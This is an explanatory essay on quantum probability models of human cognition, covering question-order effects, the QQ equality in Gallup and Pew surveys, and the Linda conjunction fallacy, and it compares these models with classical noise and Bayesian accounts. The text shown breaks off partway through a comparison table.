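# What quantum probability models of cognition do and do not imply about machine minds

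## Quantum probability without quantum physics

Quantum cognition is a research programme in psychology that models human judgments and decisions with quantum probability, the rules for calculating the chances of events in quantum mechanics, but leaves out the physics. Researchers use these rules because, in many experiments, people's answers break the rules of ordinary, or classical, probability. For example, swapping the order of two survey questions can change how many people say yes, and people sometimes rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In *Quantum Cognition*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2022) consider such findings hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with classical models.

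Claims about behaviour, brains and machines each need their own evidence. Quantum probability fits human behaviour that violates classical probability, but this does not show that the brain is a quantum device, or that a machine must be one to think like a person. Popular coverage encourages readers to confuse these claims. Neuroscience News' *Explaining Human Decision Making with Physics Theory* opens by advising anyone accused of an irrational decision to reply that they are "obeying the laws of quantum physics".

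### Three claims

The claim about behaviour is that quantum probability describes human judgments well. Researchers can test this directly by collecting people's answers, fitting a quantum model and its rivals to them, and comparing the results. Correct predictions that the model fixes in advance are stronger evidence than a good fit afterwards, because a flexible model can fit many different patterns of answers. The choice of rivals also matters, since beating a weak classical model does not rule out stronger ones.

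The claim about brains is that nervous tissue uses quantum physics when people think. Evidence for it would have to come from biology and physics, and would have to show that a structure in the neuron holds quantum states long enough to matter and that those states have a measured effect on nerve signals and choices. The best-known candidates are microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. Statistics about people's answers cannot provide this evidence, because large everyday objects can also generate quantum probabilities. Aerts (1995), in *Quantum structures*, described a macroscopic machine that does so, and applied the same explanation to a person who forms some opinions while being questioned.

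Researchers often use mathematics from physics to study other subjects without assuming that the same physical processes are involved. Busemeyer and Bruza, in *Quantum Models of Cognition and Decision*, give the example of diffusion models, which physicists developed to describe the jittering of particles in a liquid and which other researchers now apply to finance, epidemics and decision-making. A quantum model of cognition may contain a number that plays the same role as Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects in physics, but it will not have the same value.

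The claim about machines is that a machine needs quantum principles to judge as people do, or to be generally intelligent. To support this claim, one would have to show that machines without those principles must fail, and a single working counterexample would refute it. "Quantum principles" can mean quantum hardware, whose components hold quantum states, or software that calculates quantum probabilities on an ordinary computer. Showing that a machine needs the software would not show that it needs the hardware.

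The machines most often at issue are language models, which are classical neural networks, meaning networks of numerical units that run on ordinary computers. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

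### The rules in two dimensions

Classical probability starts from a set of all possibilities. An event is a subset, and "A and B" is the overlap of two subsets. The overlap is the same whichever subset comes first, so order cannot matter. All questions share one joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of answers.

Quantum probability works with directions in space instead of subsets. Two dimensions and ordinary real numbers are enough to show the method:

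1. Draw the person's mental state as an arrow of length 1. This arrow is the state vector.
2. Draw each yes/no question as two lines at right angles, one for each answer.
3. To find the probability of an answer, drop a perpendicular from the tip of the arrow onto the line for that answer. The shadow of the arrow on the line is its projection, and the squared length of the projection is the probability. If the arrow makes an angle θ with the "yes" line, the probability of yes is cos²θ and that of no is sin²θ. By Pythagoras' theorem they add up to 1.
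4. Once the person has answered, replace the arrow with its projection and stretch it back to length 1. The stretching is called renormalisation. The new arrow lies exactly along the answer just given, so the same question, put again at once, gets the same answer with certainty.

If ψ is the state vector and P is the projection onto an answer, the probability of that answer is ‖Pψ‖² and the state after it is Pψ/‖Pψ‖. A model that treats every question this way is called a projective model, and it is the standard quantum model of a question.

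*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) works through a textbook case with two questions, A and B, in which the lines for "yes to A" and "yes to B" are 45 degrees apart. Let the horizontal axis be "yes to B" and the vertical axis "no to B", and let the state vector be (0.837, 0.548). Squaring each coordinate gives the probability of that answer, so a person who hears only question B says yes with probability 0.70 and no with probability 0.30. "Yes to A" lies halfway between the axes, in the direction (0.707, 0.707). The projection of the state vector onto it has length 0.707 × 0.837 + 0.707 × 0.548 = 0.979. Squaring this length gives 0.958, the probability that a person who hears only question A says yes.

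Take the combination "yes to A, no to B". If A comes first, the person says yes with probability 0.958, and the state vector moves onto the A-yes line. That line is 45 degrees from both B answers, so each now has probability 0.5, and the combination has probability 0.958 × 0.5 = 0.479. If B comes first, the person says no with probability 0.30. The state vector moves onto the B-no line, from which "yes to A" has probability 0.5, and the combination has probability 0.15. The same two answers are three times as likely in one order as in the other. The remaining combinations follow in the same way:

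| Answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A, yes to B | 0.479 | 0.350 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.479 | 0.150 |
| No to A, yes to B | 0.021 | 0.350 |
| No to A, no to B | 0.021 | 0.150 |

A single joint distribution would make the columns identical. In both columns, though, the probabilities of the two answers differing add up to one half. This is an instance of the QQ equality, which holds in every projective model of two yes/no questions.

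The table also shows interference. A person who is asked only B says yes with probability 0.70. When A comes first, the person can reach "yes to B" through either a yes or a no to A, and the probabilities of these two paths add up to 0.479 + 0.021 = 0.50. Without question A, the projection onto "yes to B" is the sum of two pieces, of lengths 0.692 and 0.145, and the probability is the square of that sum. With question A, the probability is the sum of their squares. The difference is the cross term, 2 × 0.692 × 0.145 = 0.20. In other cases the cross term is negative, and asking A first makes a yes to B more likely.

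The change of state in step 4 differs from the familiar updating of a probability on new information because it can change the overall chance of a later answer. Busemeyer and Bruza use a pair of dice to discuss the objection that the two are the same. Learning that the first die shows a 4 raises the chance that the sum exceeds 5 from 26 in 36 to 5 in 6. But averaged over everything the first die might show, the chance is still 26 in 36. In the example above, asking question A lowers the overall chance of "yes to B" from 0.70 to 0.50, even for an experimenter who ignores the answer to A.

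Questions like A and B are incompatible because their projections give different results in different orders. Busemeyer and Bruza suggest that guilt and punishment may be incompatible for a juror, while a defendant's gender and height are probably not. If every pair of questions were compatible, quantum and classical probabilities would agree. Working models often use more than two dimensions, where an answer can be a line, a plane or a larger subspace, and they allow complex numbers. The procedure of projecting, squaring and renormalising stays the same.

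Supporters of the approach disagree about what the arrow represents. For Busemeyer and Bruza, an undecided juror can be in a superposition, a state in which either verdict is possible and no hidden fact determines which it will be. In their view, asking the juror for a verdict creates it. Aerts concluded instead that quantum probabilities reflect missing knowledge and are compatible with determinism overall. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, so a good fit to people's answers does not show which is correct.

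### Bayesian models and other classical models

The worked example rules out a single joint distribution but not every classical model, and much of the confusion about quantum cognition starts when people conflate the two.

In a Bayesian model, a person has a definite mental state s, which the experimenter may not know. The state sets a probability M(x | s) for each answer x. Answering reveals something about s but does not change it. If ρ(s) is the probability that the person starts in state s, the probability of answer a to question A and answer b to question B is the sum, over all states, of ρ(s) × M(a | s) × M(b | s). Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so a Bayesian model cannot produce an order effect, which is a change in answer probabilities when the order of two questions is reversed.

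A classical state-changing model drops the assumption that answering a question leaves the person's state unchanged. It specifies P(x, s′ | s), the probability that a person in state s gives answer x and ends up in state s′. The technical literature calls this a classical instrument. The Bayesian model is the special case in which s′ always equals s. The extra freedom isn't quantum. Measurement can change the thing measured in classical physics too, as when a cold thermometer cools the tea it is placed in.

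Tull and Ozawa show that two states are enough for an order effect. Suppose a switch is set to either "yes" or "no". Question A reads the position and leaves it unchanged, while question B reads the position and then flips the switch. If the switch starts at "yes" and A comes first, both answers are yes. If B comes first, the answer to B is yes, the switch flips, and the answer to A is no. The probability of two yeses is therefore 1 when A comes first and 0 when B does, although the model is deterministic and uses no vectors or projections.

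Many writers use "classical" for the Bayesian model alone, partly because of the tradition they are arguing with. Cognitive scientists have built many models of the mind on Bayesian inference, and in these models a person answers from knowledge they already have. Pothos and Busemeyer reason that answering creates no new information for the person, so under classical theory it cannot affect later responses. There is also a practical reason to leave out general state-changing models, which must specify where every state goes after every answer and so usually need more parameters. In a Bayesian model, answering leaves the state unchanged, and in a projective model, the description of the question already determines the projection. Limiting the comparison to these simpler models is defensible, but "classical models cannot explain this" then means only that Bayesian models cannot.

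Bayesian modellers have also offered explanations for some of the findings. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026) describes a model in which people hold coherent classical probabilities, but noise distorts the judgments they report, especially for complex events. This model can reproduce some of the apparent errors people make about combinations of events. It is less able to explain question-order effects, because noise that doesn't change the mental state cannot make answers depend on the order of the questions.

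### The programme and its position on the brain

The idea of applying quantum theory to human thought is almost as old as the theory itself. Niels Bohr, one of its founders, believed that parts of it could help explain how people think, though he never turned the idea into a formal model of cognition. *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2013) traces his notion of incompatibility back to the psychologist William James.

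*An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, a 2018 draft by Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues, dates the programme from *Applications of quantum statistics in psychological studies of decision processes* (Aerts and Aerts, 1995). Diederik Aerts's group in Brussels did much of the early work. In *Quantum theory and human perception of the macro-world*, he traces some of the programme's origins to the late 1970s, when he was puzzling over why standard quantum theory could not describe separate objects, though everyday life is full of them. Andrei Khrennikov, another pioneer in the 1990s, prefers the label "quantum-like" for models that use the formalism without the physics.

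Applications to data became more common after a special issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 2009. Jerome Busemeyer, a mathematical psychologist at Indiana University, and Peter Bruza then wrote the field's standard textbook, now in its second edition. Busemeyer also wrote the 2013 article with Emmanuel Pothos, a psychologist in London, which brought the debate to a wide audience in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* (Huang, Epping and colleagues, 2025) reviews quantum models of memory, perception, similarity, causal inference and the combination of concepts, as well as of judgment and choice, and compares the models in each area with non-quantum alternatives. *Preface (Part I)* (Busemeyer, Chichilnisky and colleagues, 2025) introduces a double issue of a journal on quantum theory and topology in models of decision-making.

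Pothos and Busemeyer called themselves "agnostic" about the physics of the brain in 2013, and in 2022 they wrote that the use of quantum probability in cognitive science makes no assumptions about neurophysiology. The abstract of *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?* describes the research as "not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer". Pothos and colleagues went further in their draft, writing "we assume a fully classical brain". Under that assumption, ordinary neurons produce quantum-like patterns in thoughts and answers.

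Being agnostic about whether the brain is classical is different from assuming that it is, but both positions define the scope of a model and neither is a finding about the brain. A quantum model of judgment could be correct in every detail whether the brain turned out to be classical or quantum. Tull and Ozawa also leave both possibilities open when they write that quantum-like accounts of mental processes may or may not emerge from a classical system such as a neural network.

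## The Clinton–Gore poll: answers that depend on question order

On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether US president Bill Clinton and his vice-president, Al Gore, were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. The share who said yes for Clinton was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, it was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was asked about first, but only 3 points when each was asked about second. The pollster David Moore, who reviewed the poll in 2002, called this a consistency effect and attributed it to how similar the two men seemed to the public.

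Pollsters already knew that question order can move answers. Quantum modellers took an interest in this poll because of a quantity that hardly moved. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, tabulated the pairs of answers from the 879 people who said yes or no to both questions:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
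| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

The middle two rows give the share of people whose answers differed. It was 0.221 with Clinton first and 0.225 with Gore first. (The table leaves out people with no opinion, so its ratings are somewhat higher than Gallup's: 53% and 59% for Clinton, 76% and 67% for Gore.)

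### Why the two rates match in a projective model

In a projective model, the two disagreement rates must be equal, a result called the QQ equality. The proof uses little more than Pythagoras' theorem. Let P and P′ be the projections onto "yes to A" and "no to A", and Q and Q′ the projections onto "yes to B" and "no to B". Any vector is the sum of its P part and its P′ part, which are at right angles, and likewise for Q and Q′. The probability of two answers in a row is the squared length of the state vector after both projections, without renormalising in between.

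1. Project the state vector ψ onto both "yes" answers and take the difference between the results: d = Pψ − Qψ.
2. Split d along the answers to B. Its "no to B" part is Q′Pψ − Q′Qψ. The second term is zero, because Qψ lies entirely within "yes to B". That leaves Q′Pψ, whose squared length is the probability of yes to A followed by no to B.
3. The "yes to B" part of d is QPψ − Qψ. Since ψ = Pψ + P′ψ, this equals −QP′ψ, whose squared length is the probability of no to A followed by yes to B.
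4. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to ‖d‖². This is the probability that the answers differ when A comes first.
5. Now split the same d along the answers to A. The parts are PQ′ψ and −P′Qψ, and their squared lengths are the probabilities of the two mismatched pairs when B comes first. These also add up to ‖d‖².

In the worked example with lines 45 degrees apart, the two projections are (0.692, 0.692) and (0.837, 0). The squared distance between them is 0.5, which equals the disagreement rate in both columns.

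The proof holds for any number of dimensions, any state vector and any angle between the questions. If the equality holds for each respondent, it also holds for the whole sample, even if respondents start with different state vectors, provided that the same mix of people gets each question order. The proof assumes that only the first answer changes a person's state between the two questions.

The model alone could not have predicted the shifts in the ratings, or even that Clinton would gain and Gore would lose. In Wang and Busemeyer's version, the shifts depend on an index of similarity between the two "yes" projections, which researchers estimate from the data. For this poll, Clinton's shift gives an index of 0.840 and Gore's gives 0.842. The match between the two estimates is another form of the QQ equality.

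### Testing the prediction

The QQ equality has no adjustable parameters, so no choice of dimensions, state or angle lets a projective model fit different disagreement rates in the two question orders. Classical probability alone does not require the rates to match, because different people answer in each order. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, published in July 2026, describes the equality as a falsifiable signature of quantum-like structure.

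Wang and Busemeyer began with the four Gallup polls in Moore's review and two experiments of their own. Their z statistic is the difference between the two disagreement rates divided by the difference expected from chance. A value above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts against the equality.

| Questions A and B | Answers differ, A first | Answers differ, B first | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton and Gore honest? | 0.221 | 0.225 | −0.11 |
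| Are Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest? | 0.403 | 0.406 | −0.09 |
| Do many white people dislike black people, and the reverse? | 0.179 | 0.198 | −0.74 |
| Should Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 0.342 | 0.191 | 5.30 |
| The racial hostility questions, in the laboratory | 0.353 | 0.278 | 1.22 |
| Affirmative action for minorities and for women, in the laboratory | 0.203 | 0.160 | 0.83 |

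Five of the six pass. The laboratory tests are weak because only 106 to 118 people answered in each order. In the racial hostility experiment, a gap of up to about 12 percentage points would have passed, compared with between 5 and 6 points in the Clinton–Gore poll.

The baseball poll badly violates the equality. Wang and Busemeyer argued that the model should fail there, because Gallup's interviewers introduced each player with a sentence about the gambling scandal that had made him ineligible. Something other than the first answer could therefore change a respondent's state between the two questions. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) challenges this exemption. If the background sentence counts as part of the question, each respondent heard two longer questions with nothing in between, and the equality should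 hold. Wang and Busemeyer's reading is plausible, but they offered it a decade after Moore published the data, so it was not an advance prediction.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) later ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They analysed 72 datasets: 70 national surveys with 651 to 3,006 respondents each, and two laboratory experiments. According to Inside Science, four of the surveys came from Gallup and the other 66 were run by the Pew Research Center between 2001 and 2011. In each dataset, one group heard a pair of related questions in one order and another group heard them in reverse.

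The analysis used another form of the equality, in which reversing the order must change the share of people who say yes twice and the share who say no twice by equal and opposite amounts. Between the two columns of the Clinton–Gore table, the double yeses rise by 7.3 points and the double noes fall by 7.6. Wang and colleagues plotted these pairs of changes, with one point for each dataset. If the equality holds, the points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of −1. They fell close enough to this line that Ohio State University wrote of "unusual accuracy for the social sciences" in its announcement.

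Costello and Watts (2018), in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, note that most of the 72 datasets contained statistically significant order effects, so the match was not simply due to a lack of them. The symmetry disappeared when a third question came between the two, as one would expect if it depends on the answer just given.

Later work found the same pattern in other tasks. *Does the coexistence of literal and figurative meanings in metaphor comprehension yield novel meaning?* (2023) found it in 949 responses about metaphorical sentences. Costello and Watts also describe a 2017 experiment by James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood, in which people estimated a candidate's chance of winning a presidential nomination after learning the results of two primary elections. The order of the results changed the estimates, but a version of the equality held on average.

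The surveys are stronger evidence together than individually. If about a quarter of respondents answer the two questions differently, a survey of 651 people split into halves cannot reliably detect a gap between the halves smaller than 6 or 7 points, and even a survey of 3,006 people will miss gaps of up to 3 points. So the surveys show that the equality holds approximately across many topics, but there could be small violations in any one of them.

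Passing this test does not mean that the simple picture of an arrow and two pairs of lines describes the poll. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived a stricter condition for models in which each answer is a single line. The chance of moving from one line to another depends only on the angle between them, so it is the same in both directions. In such a model, four probabilities in the poll would have to be equal:

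- yes to Gore after yes to Clinton, which was 0.92;
- yes to Clinton after yes to Gore, 0.74;
- no to Gore after no to Clinton, 0.62;
- no to Clinton after no to Gore, 0.89.

Allowing respondents to differ in their starting states, or in the angle between the questions, does not free the simpler model from the stricter condition. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found that most of the datasets they examined failed this condition. A projective model of the poll must therefore represent answers as planes or larger subspaces, as Wang and Busemeyer intended for serious use. These larger models are harder to test because the stricter condition no longer applies to them.

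### Sometimes repeating the last answer

The QQ equality's support for quantum probability depends on whether classical models can match the same data. Bayesian models satisfy the equality trivially, because they have no order effects. Wang and Busemeyer considered two classical ways to add them. One gives each question order its own joint distribution, but that only redescribes the results. The other is a Markov model, in which a person moves between states with fixed probabilities. Wang and Busemeyer argued that Markov models do not generally satisfy the equality, but some simple classical rules do.

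*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026), which adapts the equality into a test for language models, proves this for a rule that anyone might follow in an interview. The person repeats the previous answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first.

Let a be the probability of a yes to question A when it comes first, and b the same for question B. When A comes first, the answers can differ only if the person does not repeat, so the probabilities of the two mismatched pairs are:

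- yes to A, no to B: a × (1 − r) × (1 − b)
- no to A, yes to B: (1 − a) × (1 − r) × b

The total is (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]. Swapping a and b leaves this expression unchanged, so the disagreement rate is the same when B comes first, and the QQ equality holds for every value of a, b and r. There is still an order effect. When B comes second, it gets a yes with probability ra + (1 − r)b, which differs from b by r(a − b). When A comes second, its probability of a yes changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Producing both results requires only a memory of the last answer, without vectors or projections.

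The rule closely matches the shifts in Gallup's percentages. It multiplies the gap between the two ratings by 1 − 2r, where r is the repeat rate, so a fall from 18 points to 3 requires r to be about 0.42. Clinton should then gain 7.5 points and Gore should lose 7.5. The actual changes were 7 and 8. But the rule gives a disagreement rate of 0.58 × 0.50, or about 0.29, when the actual rate is about 0.22. This calculation combines Gallup's percentages with rates that leave out people without opinions, but the misfit remains when all the figures come from the 879 people in the table. In that case r is about 0.33, and the rule gives a disagreement rate of 0.32.

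The rule fails here because it assumes that people who don't repeat themselves answer the two questions independently. Someone who trusted Clinton in 1997 was probably more likely to trust Gore. A classical model can include this correlation by giving each respondent a private opinion of each man. Suppose that 47% trust both men, 28% trust only Gore, 5% trust only Clinton and 20% trust neither, and that everyone repeats their last answer about one time in three. A respondent's two answers then differ only when their private opinions differ and they don't repeat, which again has the same probability in both orders. This model gives a disagreement rate of 0.22 and reproduces all eight numbers in the table to within about one percentage point.

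So the Clinton–Gore poll alone gives no reason to prefer quantum probability to a classical model with memory. The repetition rule fits the wider collection of surveys less well. Under this rule, two ratings always move towards each other by equal amounts, and a bigger initial gap produces a bigger shift. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues tested a repetition model of this type in their supporting material and found a correlation of only 0.04 between the shifts and the initial gaps.

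Repetition cannot explain the results of two of the Gallup polls, even if the repeat rate varies from one survey to another. Gingrich's rating fell from 48% to 41% when the question about him came second, while Dole's rose from 69% to 71%, so the gap between them widened. In the racial hostility poll, both figures rose, from 42% to 54% and from 46% to 56%.

Under this rule, the equality also depends on people repeating a yes as readily as a no, which they may not do. If they repeat a yes more readily, the two disagreement rates differ by the difference in repeat rates times the difference between a and b. This is a point in favour of the projective model, which needs no such condition. But the violation can be small. With repeat rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and an 18-point gap between the ratings, it is 3.6 points, too little for a poll the size of the Clinton–Gore one to detect. Wang and colleagues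 also examined an anchoring model, in which the first answer pulls the second towards it. That model satisfies the equality only if the pull is equally strong in both orders.

In *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) responded to a challenge from Wang and colleagues to find a suitable classical account. They presented a class of repeat-choice models that yield the QQ equality and fit the data about as well as the quantum model does. If so, the equality is not evidence for one approach over the other, although the quantum modellers still deserve credit for predicting it before anyone had tested it.

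Costello and Watts offer another classical account, in which people estimate probabilities by sampling from memory and sometimes misread what they retrieve. The model can explain the QQ equality if the first question also primes the answer to the second. Their main argument against the quantum model comes from people's numerical estimates of probability. Classical probability requires that P(A) + P(B) equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). People's estimates obeyed this rule closely, with average errors between −0.07 and 0.03 across several experiments, but the same estimates broke related rules by 0.20 to 0.43. Costello and Watts show that the quantum model cannot produce both results. Their argument assumes that one model should cover both yes/no answers and numerical estimates. Quantum modellers have applied theirs to both, but the objection would not apply to a model restricted to yes/no answers.

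### When people stand by an earlier answer

Projective models have a more basic difficulty when an interviewer repeats the first question. Most people who call Clinton honest and then give an opinion of Gore would presumably call Clinton honest again if asked a second time. Researchers call this response replicability. But in the example with lines 45 degrees apart, a yes to A puts the state vector on the A-yes line, and either answer to B moves it 45 degrees away, so yes and no are equally likely when A is asked again.

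Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues proved in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that changing the angle or adding dimensions cannot give a projective model both order effects and fully repeatable answers for the same pair of questions. For a yes to A to survive a yes to B, the projection Q must keep a vector in the "yes to A" subspace inside that subspace. If this holds for a whole range of nearby starting states, and not just for one specially chosen state, then QP = PQP, where P is the projection onto "yes to A". Because P and Q are projections, reversing the order of the factors on both sides gives another true equation, PQ = PQP. Together the two equations give PQ = QP, so the questions are compatible and there is no order effect.

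Khrennikov and colleagues also examined POVMs, a broader class of quantum measurements that allow for noisy answers. To make answers repeatable, these measurements have to reduce to ordinary projections, and the conflict between repeatable answers and order effects returns. The researchers added that this combination also challenges conventional cognitive theories. Busemeyer was one of the four authors, so the problem was raised partly from within the programme.

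How serious this problem is depends on how consistently people repeat their answers. Khrennikov and colleagues claimed such consistency only for a large class of questions, and gave the counterexample of someone who wants a chocolate bar but may change their mind after being reminded that they want to lose weight. They based the claim on what one would expect of a typical respondent, and *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) still calls the effect "heuristically evident".

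Busemeyer and Wang (2017) tested the objection experimentally in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*. They asked 325 people about an issue A, then an incompatible issue B, then A again, using 12 sets of issues that had shown order effects before. Quantum theory implies that the second answer to A should be uncertain, and they reported that the results supported this prediction. The finding weakens the objection, because people do not always repeat their first answer. It does not favour quantum probability over classical state-changing models, in which an intervening question can also change a later answer.

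Other researchers accepted that people repeat their earlier answers and changed the model. In *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (2019), Ozawa and Khrennikov replaced projections with quantum instruments, which specify the probability of each answer and the resulting change of state with fewer restrictions. The modeller can choose changes that preserve earlier answers, which let Ozawa and Khrennikov combine order effects with response replicability. Their *Modeling Combination of Question Order Effect, Response Replicability Effect, and QQ-Equality* (2020) added the QQ equality.

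Projective models had to satisfy the QQ equality, so its success in 72 datasets confirmed a risky prediction. The more general quantum models used in the repair can violate it, as Kang points out, so a modeller has to select a version in which it holds. These models also let the modeller choose how answers change the mental state, so they should be compared with classical models that allow the same choice. Tull and Ozawa note that even deterministic classical models of this kind can show order effects, repeated answers and the equality together.

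## Linda, the prisoner's dilemma and judged faces: probabilities that do not add up

In the Clinton–Gore poll, which showed order effects, an interviewer asked both questions aloud. Quantum modellers apply the same mathematics to single judgments and choices by assuming that people silently answer one question on the way to another. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which people's answers break the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of B equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "B without A", so B can never be less probable than either of them.

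### The feminist bank teller

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They then asked people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 participants, 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more likely than the first, and judging it more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

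Pothos and Busemeyer report that people still make the error after attempts to make sure that they understand the statements as intended, and don't read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2009), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, review studies in which the error rate stayed high even when the list also included "feminist and not a bank teller". People also made the error when they were betting and when experimenters paid them for correct answers, and physicians made it about medical cases. People who had studied statistics made it less often. In a version that Pothos and Busemeyer describe, people thought a Scandinavian was more likely to have blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair, even though everyone with both clearly has blond hair.

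The size of the error depends on the events. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991) asked for numerical estimates and found these averages:

| Pair of events | More likely event | Less likely event | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| One likely, one unlikely | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Both likely | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The average estimates showed the conjunction fallacy only for mixed pairs like Linda's, which combine a likely description with an unlikely one. People make a similar error with "or", judging "A or B" less likely than A alone. When Morier and Borgida (1984) used the Linda story, the average estimate was 0.83 for "feminist" but only 0.60 for "feminist or bank teller".

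### Linda in two dimensions

*A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors* (Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues, 2011) assumes that the story about Linda sets a person's state vector, and that someone judging a combination evaluates its parts one after the other. The full model allows many dimensions, but two are enough to produce the fallacy.

The horizontal axis represents "feminist" and the vertical axis "not feminist". The state vector, (0.987, −0.156), lies 9 degrees below the "feminist" axis. The line for "bank teller" lies 72 degrees above that axis, so it is 81 degrees from the state vector.

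1. If the person considers only "bank teller", its probability is cos²81°, or 0.024.
2. If the person considers "feminist" first, its probability is cos²9°, or about 0.975. The state vector then moves onto the "feminist" axis.
3. From there, "bank teller" is 72 degrees away and has probability cos²72°, or 0.095. The probability of "feminist, then bank teller" is 0.975 × 0.095 = 0.093.

The combination of "feminist" and "bank teller" is almost four times as likely as "bank teller" alone because of negative interference. The two paths to "bank teller", through "feminist" and "not feminist", have probabilities of 0.093 and 0.022, which add up to 0.115. When the person considers "bank teller" directly, a cross term of −0.091 reduces this to 0.024. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that people find it hard to picture the Linda of the story in a bank, but once they accept that she is a feminist, they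 may find it less odd for a feminist to work in one.

The modeller chose these angles to produce the fallacy, and other angles remove it. If the state vector were 9 degrees above the "feminist" axis, "bank teller" alone would have a probability of 0.206 and there would be no fallacy. The order of evaluation also matters. With the original angles, "bank teller, then feminist" has a probability of only 0.002, so the model must also assume that people evaluate the more likely event first, or a cause before its effect.

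Given these assumptions, the model rules out some results. The second step multiplies the probability of the first by a number no greater than 1, so a combination can be rated more probable than the less likely event but never more probable than the more likely one. Average estimates stay within this limit, although some individuals rate a combination above both of its parts. The model also predicts that conjunction fallacies should occur together with order effects, because both require incompatible questions. Pothos and Busemeyer report that James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood confirmed this in 2018, and that the size of the fallacies stayed within the model's limits. These findings are stronger evidence for the model than its fit to the Linda problem, because the modellers did not choose the angles to produce them.

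In the two-dimensional version, as in the simple models of question order, the chance of moving between two lines is the same in both directions. The model therefore predicts that someone who learns that Linda is a bank teller will give "feminist" a probability of 0.095, which looks wrong. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci tested this symmetry in work on the conjunction fallacy and again found violations. Pothos and Busemeyer reply that the 2011 model allows larger subspaces, for which the symmetry need not hold, but these also give the model more freedom to fit the data.

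### Classical probabilities plus noise

Costello and Watts's classical account of question order, in which people sample from memory and sometimes misread what they retrieve, also covers the conjunction fallacy. They call it probability theory plus noise. To estimate how likely an event is, a person draws examples, remembered or imagined, and counts how many fit. Each example has a small chance d of being misread, so that a hit counts as a miss or a miss as a hit. If the true proportion of hits is P, the average estimate is

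(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d.

Misreadings therefore pull estimates towards one half. Costello and Watts add that combinations are harder to read, so their error rate is slightly higher. Suppose a person's memory implies a probability of 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller", with error rates of 0.10 for single events and 0.15 for combinations. The average estimates are then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.14 for "bank teller" and 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.15, or about 0.18, for the combination. The estimates show a conjunction fallacy even though the underlying probabilities are coherent.

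This answers an objection from Busemeyer and colleagues, who argued in 2009 that noise cannot explain fallacies in means and medians because averaging cancels it out. Averaging cancels errors that are equally likely to push an estimate up or down. But when an event is rare, there are many more misses to misread as hits than hits to misread as misses, so the errors push its estimate upwards on average.

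The Bayesian sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater published in 2020, makes almost the same predictions as Costello and Watts's model. In the Bayesian sampler, people read their samples correctly, but they know that a small sample is unreliable and adjust for it. Someone who finds S hits in N samples reports (S + β) / (N + 2β), where β reflects a prior expectation that extreme probabilities are rare. With one hit in ten samples and β = 1, the report is 2/12, or 0.17, instead of 0.10. The average report is again a straight-line function of P, with β / (N + 2β) in place of d. If people draw fewer samples for combinations of events, the adjustment is stronger and conjunction fallacies follow. The pull towards one half is an error in Costello and Watts's model and a sensible correction in this one, but it is hard to tell the two models apart from average estimates alone.

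Morier and Borgida's averages show how close the classical and quantum accounts can be. The noise column below uses underlying probabilities of 0.91 for "feminist", 0.20 for "bank teller" and 0.18 for both, with error rates of 0.10 for single events and 0.32 for combinations. The quantum column uses a two-dimensional model with complex numbers, set to match three of the averages. Its probability for "or" is one minus the chance of answering no to both descriptions, with "not a bank teller" considered first.

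| Judgment | Reported average | Noise | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
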